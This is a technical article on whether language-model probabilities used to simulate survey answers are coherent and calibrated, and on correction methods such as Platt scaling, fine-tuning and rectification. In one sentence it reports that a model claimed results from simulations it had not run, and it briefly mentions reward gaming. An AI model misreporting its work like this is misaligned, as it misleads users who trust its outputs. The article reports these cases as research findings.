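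Coherence between answers in one chat can be misleading, because a model can make its second answer fit its first even if the first is badly wrong. It might also have given different numbers if the questions had come in another order. For these reasons, Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Jev evaluates the questions in a request independently, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. In Li and colleagues' tests, its average negation violation was 0.064 whether they sent the ten questions together or one at a time.

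### Reversing the order of two questions

In the earlier example about savings accounts (A) and retirement accounts (B), the researcher built a joint distribution by asking about A first. Suppose the researcher starts with B instead. The model gives $P(B=\text{yes}) = 0.5$. Its probability of "yes" to A is then 0.8 if the prompt includes "yes" to B and 0.5 if it includes "no".

| Answers | A first | B first | Difference |
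|---|---|---|---|
| A = yes, B = yes | 0.42 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.02 |
| A = yes, B = no | 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.07 |
| A = no, B = yes | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.06 |
| A = no, B = no | 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.16, so the total variation distance is 0.08. Part of the difference comes from the marginal probabilities. Asking about A first implies that 58% of people have a retirement account, while the direct question gives 50%. The conditional probabilities also differ, implying an odds ratio of 3.5 in one order and 4.0 in the other.

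This disagreement sets a minimum on the model's error. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two joint distributions and $H$ the true one. For every combination of answers $k$,

$$|P_k - Q_k| \le |P_k - H_k| + |H_k - Q_k|$$

because going from $P_k$ to $Q_k$ by way of $H_k$ cannot be shorter than going directly. Adding this up over all combinations and halving gives

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) \le \text{TV}(P,H) + \text{TV}(H,Q)$$

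If both distances on the right were below half of $\text{TV}(P,Q)$, their sum would be too small. Therefore

$$\max\{\text{TV}(P,H),\ \text{TV}(Q,H)\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

In the example, at least one of the two distributions is off by 0.04 or more, whatever the true distribution is. A researcher who needs the distributions from both orders to be within 0.03 of the truth can therefore reject this model without collecting survey data. No stronger conclusion follows from the model's answers alone, because the true distribution could be exactly halfway between the two, and each would then be off by only 0.04.

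Wu and Xiao ran this check on two of their three-question cases. They had Jev complete the second and third answers in both orders. For race relations, reversing the order moved 11.9% of the probability, so at least one order had to be off by about 6.0%. For credit-card debt and car loans, it moved 8.8%, which implies an error of at least 4.4%. Every combination of the repeated responses showed a disagreement of at least 8.6% for race relations and 6.5% for debt and loans, so random variation in Jev's responses does not explain it.

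The actual errors were much larger than these minimums. In the race case, sequential completion was off by 30.7% in the original order and 24.2% in the reverse order. Separate completion gives the same distribution in either order but was still off by 23.1%, so agreement between orders doesn't show that a distribution is accurate.

The bound applies only if both orders have the same target. The order of questions in a real survey can affect people's answers, so a model given that order could reasonably produce different results for each one. In Wu and Xiao's test, both orders describe the same recorded answers, so this effect can't justify a difference in Jev's results.

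Statisticians face the same problem when they fill in missing survey answers using a separate statistical model for each question. These models may not correspond to any joint distribution, in which case the results can depend on the order in which statisticians apply them.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule says how far a new piece of information should move a probability. For the two questions in the example,

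$$\frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(\text{not } A \mid B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The probability of A before the evidence is the prior, the probability after it is the posterior, and the probabilities of the evidence if A is true and if A is false are the likelihoods. When asked about A first, the model gave a prior of 0.6 and likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.4. The posterior odds should therefore be 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, a probability of 0.72. When the researcher put "yes" to B in the prompt, the model gave A a probability of 0.8, a larger increase than its prior and likelihoods imply.

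*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to the token probabilities of base models. One of its texts ends with the name of the writer's favourite author, and the evidence is a sentence saying that the writer prefers social observers. The paper uses separate prompts to measure how much this sentence shifts the odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and how much it should shift them given the model's own likelihoods.

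Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the actual and expected shifts was 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Larger models generally did better. But the larger Llama's shifts were on average only 0.46 times as large as they should have been, and every other model in the study also shifted too little. The correlation can be high despite this, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also make the shifts look too small, so the models may react more than these figures indicate. In earlier work that Imran and colleagues discuss, Fluri and others found that GPT-4 followed Bayes' rule no better than GPT-3.5 did, although it did better on other consistency checks.

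*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 294 people who did the same task in a study by Cao and colleagues. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The participant estimates the probability that the man is the doctor, learns that one of the two recently performed surgery, and gives a new estimate. Either before or after these estimates, the participant says what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used each session's own priors and likelihoods to calculate what the posterior should have been.

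Both people's and models' posteriors were close to the calculated ones. However, the models' estimate of the share of nurses who perform surgery was almost always 0%. That makes the correct posterior 100% whatever the prior was, so the task hardly tested whether the models could combine a prior with uncertain evidence. Many people gave an estimate above 0%, which made their version of the task harder.

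Even so, the models did not always reach 100%. When Claude stated the percentages first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%, but when it stated them last, its median posterior was 95%. The order also affected people's answers, but less. A coherent forecaster would give the same posterior in either order, so Claude seems to have applied its rule about nurses fully only when the rule was already in the conversation.

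Filbry and colleagues tested longer sequences of evidence, first with a guessing game in which the model asked yes/no questions to identify an animal. They compared the probabilities it gave to candidate animals with those implied by its judgments of how well each answer fit each animal. In a second test, the model had to identify one of eight invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt gave all the priors and likelihoods, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior without relying on the model's judgments.

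None of the five open models updated accurately without written reasoning. By the end of both tests, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program using Bayes' rule did. With reasoning, three of the models came close to the exact posteriors for the proteins, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments in the animal game for up to ten questions.

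A harder version of the protein test requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python code, its posteriors were close to correct.

These results suggest that reasoning can largely solve the problem when the prompt contains the numbers, but survey prompts usually do not include them. Long prompts may add another difficulty. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in games with hidden information followed Bayes' rule less closely as the interaction went on. The same could happen in a questionnaire with many earlier answers, but the study did not test this.

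### How coherence relates to calibration

A model can be perfectly coherent but badly calibrated. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and are consistent with each other, but they are useless as forecasts. Coherent forecasts can also be calibrated but uninformative. If exactly one of three labels applies to each item, a model that always gives each label a probability of one third passes all of Li and colleagues' checks without using any information about the item.

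Good average calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose that in the earlier example of two equal groups, the model gives the correct 20% and 80% when asked whether each person has a retirement account. When asked whether each person does not have one, it gives 50% for everyone. Half of the people have no account, so both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But each person's two probabilities sum to 0.7 in one group and 1.3 in the other. The average sum is still 1, so a researcher has to check the sum for each person to find the inconsistency.

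In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found a case in which the better calibrated of two confidence measures looked less coherent. They used questions that take two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. A model should be at least as confident about the birthplace when given the director's name as it is about the whole question. When the researchers measured a Qwen model's confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. The confidence it stated in words broke the rule on only 4.9%, mainly because it was close to 100% nearly every time. On a separate set of factual questions, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.78, compared with 0.25 for agreement between samples.

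The 31% probably includes some sampling noise, since an agreement rate based on 16 answers can have a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. Matta and colleagues conclude that calibration and coherence are unrelated, a stronger claim than their results support. In one of their tests, asking a small Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and brought its confidence in two-step questions 41% closer to what the product rule requires.

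The two properties do meet when the probabilities are exactly right. If every answer equals the true probability given the information in the prompt, all the answers come from a single distribution. A statement and its negation then sum to one, and both orders of two questions give the same result:

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

Correct conditional probabilities must therefore be coherent, so if a model's probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong. By the same argument as for the order bound, if the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1.10, at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more.

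Incoherence can also reveal a calibration error even when the correct labels are unknown. Each item in Li and colleagues' test has exactly one correct label out of three, so one third of the single-label statements are true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.380, which is about 5 percentage points too high. The three-way question would not have revealed this error, because its probabilities always average one third.

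## Experiments in correcting the probabilities

Researchers can use human answers to correct a model's probabilities as well as to test them. Some corrections adjust the probabilities after the model produces them, and others retrain the model. How well a correction works on new questions or new people is also a clue to what was wrong with the original probabilities.

### Recalibration on held-out cases

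The cheapest correction leaves the model alone and replaces each probability $p$ with another, $q$. In a standard version called Platt scaling,

$$q = \sigma\!\left(a + b\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The researcher chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on some cases with known outcomes, then measures calibration on other cases. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a=0$ and $b=1/\tau$. With two options it never moves a probability across 0.5, so it can reduce overconfidence but cannot generally correct probabilities that are all too low. In the earlier example, a model gave 10% and 30% to two groups with true rates of 20% and 80%. No temperature raises the 30% above 50%, but Platt scaling with $a=3.1$ and $b=2.05$ corrects both forecasts. A third method, isotonic regression, can fit a curve of any shape that never reverses the order of the probabilities.

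In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das tested corrections to Jev's probabilities on Texas crash reports. Three coders judged whether 400 reports stated certain facts, such as that a driver was tired or was using a phone. This gave 2,416 usable judgments on 16 yes/no variables. When the judgments were weighted to represent the wider sample of reports, the facts were present in 2.7% of cases, but Jev's average probability was 4.8%. Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on half the reports and scored them on the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits. Either method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

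On the full set of judgments, the best coefficients were $a=-0.82$ and $b=1.63$. They change 0.90 to 0.94, 0.50 to 0.31 and 0.01 to about 0.0002. The last change largely undoes the distortion caused by Jev's smallest probability of 0.01, though all the cases that received 0.01 still have the same probability as each other after the correction.

Eleven variables had enough positive cases to be corrected separately. Their median ECE fell from 0.0261 to 0.0034, and ten of them improved. The exception was vehicle defects, where Jev had missed 46% of the reports that mentioned one. Recalibration keeps cases in the same order, so it cannot recover information that the model missed. The information was in the reports, since two frontier language models recovered it from the same text.

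### Transfer to other questions and populations

All of these cases came from one collection of crash reports. *Typed Decision Models* reviews tests in which Jev judged the quality and factual accuracy of text. Temperatures fitted on small pilot sets gave uneven results even on other items from the same task, and the best temperature differed widely between tasks. On benchmarks for detecting misbehaviour by AI systems, Jev's ECE was 0.047 when the benchmarks were combined, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. Jev's average probability was above the base rate on some benchmarks and below it on others, so the errors partly cancelled in the combined data. A single correction fitted to that data would leave most of these errors in place.

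Wu and Xiao's traditional-values questions allow a small test of whether a correction fitted to some survey questions transfers to others. Fitting Platt scaling to Jev's two workplace forecasts for men, one for men with traditional values and one for men without, gives $a=0.80$ and $b=0.33$. The table shows the effect of applying the same correction to the other forecasts.

| Forecasts | Average error before | Average error after |
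|---|---|---|
| Workplace, men (used for fitting) | 22 points | 0 points |
| Workplace, women | 27 points | 5 points |
| Parenting, men | 23 points | 26 points |
| Parenting, women | 27 points | 32 points |

The correction works well for women answering the same question but makes the forecasts for a different question worse. It fixes the conditional probabilities on the workplace question because Jev's probabilities change too much in response to the earlier answer, and the small value of $b$ shrinks that change. Fitting the correction required linked answers to the workplace question itself.

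A change in the base rate can also make a correction inaccurate. Suppose the corrected probabilities are right in a population where 20% say yes, and the researcher moves to one where 60% do. If the facts in the prompt are equally informative in both populations, each person's odds of saying yes should be six times as high, so a corrected forecast of 0.30 should become 0.72. The old correction will still give 0.30 unless the model's own forecasts have changed with the population.

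### Regression on answer shares

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, correct a model's estimates of how whole groups divide among the answer options. They fit a regression that predicts the share of people who chose each option from the share the model gave it, then rescale the predictions to sum to one. They tested 15 models on three surveys, using questions left out of the fitting.

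The correction raised the alignment score by an average of 16.3 points out of 100. For the five main models, the gain was only about 5 points when the models wrote out percentages, which were already the most accurate readout. One to ten complete distributions were usually enough to fit the regression.

Some of the improvement may come from replacing the model's answers with equal probabilities, which can easily score better than an overconfident forecast. On the World Values Survey, with no group named in the prompt, nine of the 15 combinations of main model and readout had the same score after correction, 80.3. This would happen if the regression gave the model's answers no weight, since every option would then get the same value and rescaling would make the probabilities equal.

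The method improves marginal distributions on average, but not for every group. With written percentages, the average score rose from 70 to 81 for Central Africa and fell from 86 to 84 for Northern Europe. Kambhatla and colleagues also warn that a correction fitted to an old survey may need refitting as opinions change.

### Training on survey distributions

Fine-tuning can teach a model the answer shares directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained base models on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel and the answer shares of 22 groups. For each group and question, training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the group's answer shares and the model's probabilities from label scoring. This divergence equals the average log loss on the group's answers, apart from a constant.

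They tested the models on OpinionQA, which uses other waves of the same panel, and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answer shares.

| Forecast | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
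| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows the distance that sampling error alone would produce. Fine-tuning removed about 40% of the avoidable error on OpinionQA and half on the General Social Survey. A smaller model, Llama 2 7B, improved almost as much for age groups absent from its training data as for those included. More training data would reduce the error further, but slowly. A random quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce one model's distance on OpinionQA to 0.07.

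Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same loss on the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions and scored them by one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so that 1 is a perfect match. Training raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's average score from 0.613 to 0.823. The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 for new countries on familiar questions, but only about 0.78 on new questions. On a Pew survey not used in training, its score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for one set of countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for another.

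Before training on answer shares, the base version of this model did much better than the instruction-tuned version, at 0.765. Afterwards the two were nearly equal, so this training can undo much of the damage that instruction tuning does to label probabilities.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The trained model still scored 0.786, keeping more than 80% of the improvement from training. It had mostly learned how people in many countries tend to answer, and much less about how countries differ. Its forecasts also varied less between countries than people's answers do. The method is therefore most likely to fail on a new country with unusual opinions.

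*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, Distribution Shift Alignment, instead trains a model on how answers shift from group to group and needs 53% to 69% less real data. All these methods correct the answer shares for one question at a time and do not teach a model which answers the same person tends to give to different questions.

### Correcting an estimate with a few human answers

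If a researcher can question a small random sample of the target population, the sample can correct the model's estimate directly. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, call this rectification. The model predicts answers $\hat y_i$ for $N$ people who were not asked. For the $n$ people who were, the researcher has both the real answer $y_j$ and the model's prediction $\hat y_j$. The corrected average is

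$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j)$$

Suppose the model predicts that 70% of a large group have a retirement account. Among 100 people who were asked, it predicts 69%, but only 55% say they have one. With $\lambda=1$, the corrected estimate is 0.70 + (0.55 − 0.69) = 0.56. With $\lambda=0$, the formula doesn't use the model's predictions, and the estimate is 0.55.

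Krsteski and colleagues tested this on a US diet survey and two questions from the American Trends Panel. Without correction, four ways of simulating answers missed the population average by 35% to 86% of its value, averaged over the three questions. With 100 human answers and $\lambda$ chosen to minimize the estimate's variance, the errors fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

The estimates relied mostly on the human answers, with the chosen $\lambda$ averaging only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. Adding the model made estimates from the 100 human answers about as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 answers on average, and from 114 in the best case. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

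They also asked how best to divide 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between fine-tuning and rectification. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to rectification. Correcting the overall average improved the estimates for six of the seven subgroups they report, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Rectification corrects one population figure but does not change the individual simulated answers. The figure can be a joint probability, such as the share of people with both a car loan and card debt, if the people in the human sample answered both questions. A new population or question requires new human answers, and the guarantee does not hold if the sample does not represent the population.

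### FullRespondent-LLM

Huang and colleagues found that training on single questions gives better answer shares, while sequential training gives more realistic relations between answers. Their system, FullRespondent-LLM, combines both kinds of training in three stages.

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tune a model on one answer at a time, with the respondent's background in the prompt. They then average the model's probabilities over the people in each group, defined for example by country, gender and age band, to get a target share for every answer in that group.

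The second stage fine-tunes another model on complete questionnaires. For a person with background $x$ and answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, it minimizes

$$-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\ln p(y_s \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{s-1})$$

with the questions in random order. By the chain rule, this is the log loss for the person's whole set of answers. The trained model then generates 16 complete questionnaires for each person in the target population, conditioning on its own earlier answers.

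The third stage changes how often each generated questionnaire appears, without editing any answers. If $P(y)$ is the share of a group's generated questionnaires with the answers $y$, the researchers look for the distribution $Q$ that minimizes

$$\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

while matching all the target shares from the first stage. The solution multiplies $P(y)$ by one factor for each answer in the questionnaire. A procedure called iterative proportional fitting finds the factors. It takes one question, multiplies the weight of every questionnaire by the target share of its answer divided by the current share, and moves to the next question. It repeats the cycle until all the shares match.

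In the earlier example, 60% of a model's respondents had savings, 58% had a retirement account and 42% had both. Suppose the targets for savings and retirement accounts are both 50%. The first step multiplies the weight of everyone with savings by 0.50/0.60 and of everyone without by 0.50/0.40. The share with a retirement account is then 55%, so the second step multiplies the weight of everyone with an account by 0.50/0.55 and of everyone without by 0.50/0.45. This moves the savings share slightly away from 50%, and repeating the two steps corrects it. After the repeated steps, 32.6% have both, and the odds ratio is still 3.5 because the factors cancel. If the true odds ratio were 4.8, reweighting would not correct the error.

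Huang and colleagues tested the system on the European survey of values and the international survey of teachers. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on the European survey. The first two columns of numbers are Jensen-Shannon divergences from the real answers, and the last is the average error in Cronbach's alpha.

| Test | Training | Single answers | Combinations | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
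| New countries | Single-question | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| | Sequential | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| | FullRespondent-LLM | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| New questions | Single-question | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.363 |
| | Sequential | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
| | FullRespondent-LLM | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| Both new | Single-question | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| | Sequential | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| | FullRespondent-LLM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

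FullRespondent-LLM had the lowest errors for combinations and for alpha in all 12 model-survey-test settings. It also did well when trained on only 1,000 respondents, with a divergence for combinations of 0.022 on new questions, compared with 0.042 for single-question training.

The combined method beat the sequential baseline mainly because its second stage was trained better, which removed most of the trade-off before reweighting. The baseline used a fixed question order and updated the model after each question, while the second stage used random orders and learned from whole questionnaires. On new questions, the second stage's output before reweighting had divergences of 0.027 for single answers and 0.028 for combinations. Reweighting lowered them to 0.024 and 0.022 in that comparison.

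The remaining error came largely from the target shares. When the researchers used targets based on the real answers, the divergence for combinations spanning two topics fell from 0.060 to 0.020. They also proved that, with exact targets and a full range of generated questionnaires, reweighting cannot increase the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real joint distribution to the model's. Reweighting with wrong targets can make the result worse.

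The system corrects the marginal distributions through its targets and the joint distribution through its second model. An indirect test suggests that the conditional probabilities improve too. Huang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the generated questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's other answers and demographics. On real people in familiar countries, this model had a log loss of 1.421, close to the 1.411 of the same model trained on real questionnaires.

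On a new population, the system could fail if the first model gets the shares wrong or if the correlations between answers are different there. It could also fail if the second model never generates an answer that people in the population give, because reweighting cannot add questionnaires containing that answer.

### Results of training with calibration rewards

Rewards based on the Brier score favour calibrated probabilities in theory, and the published results show a modest benefit. *SanSi* (2026) compared such a reward with an ordinary supervised loss for training a typed decision model. Over three runs, the average ECE was 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 with the supervised loss, at almost the same accuracy. In a test of transfer to similar tasks, the ECE was 0.129 with the reward and 0.149 without it, so most of the miscalibration remained.

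Other work trains models to state their confidence in words. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this to confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the final answer. Some rewards favour a wrong answer given with low confidence, as in the earlier example with log loss. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues experimented with rewards that a model could game, but showed no concrete evidence of gaming on practical datasets.

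Training with these rewards against an answer key does not correct the model's estimates of population shares. That would require using real respondents' answers as the outcomes. Correcting conditional probabilities would also require including those respondents' earlier answers in the prompts. The trained probabilities could be wrong again for a new population with different base rates.

TypeSafe says its undisclosed training method optimizes Jev's probabilities against outcomes. According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, the company has published no measurements of Jev's calibration. *Typed Decision Models* describes a third-party attempt to reproduce the method on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The attempt raised the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by about eight points, which was less than the gap to larger models without such training. Despite TypeSafe's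 training, Jev's average probability on the crash reports was about 80% too high before Rafe and Das corrected it.
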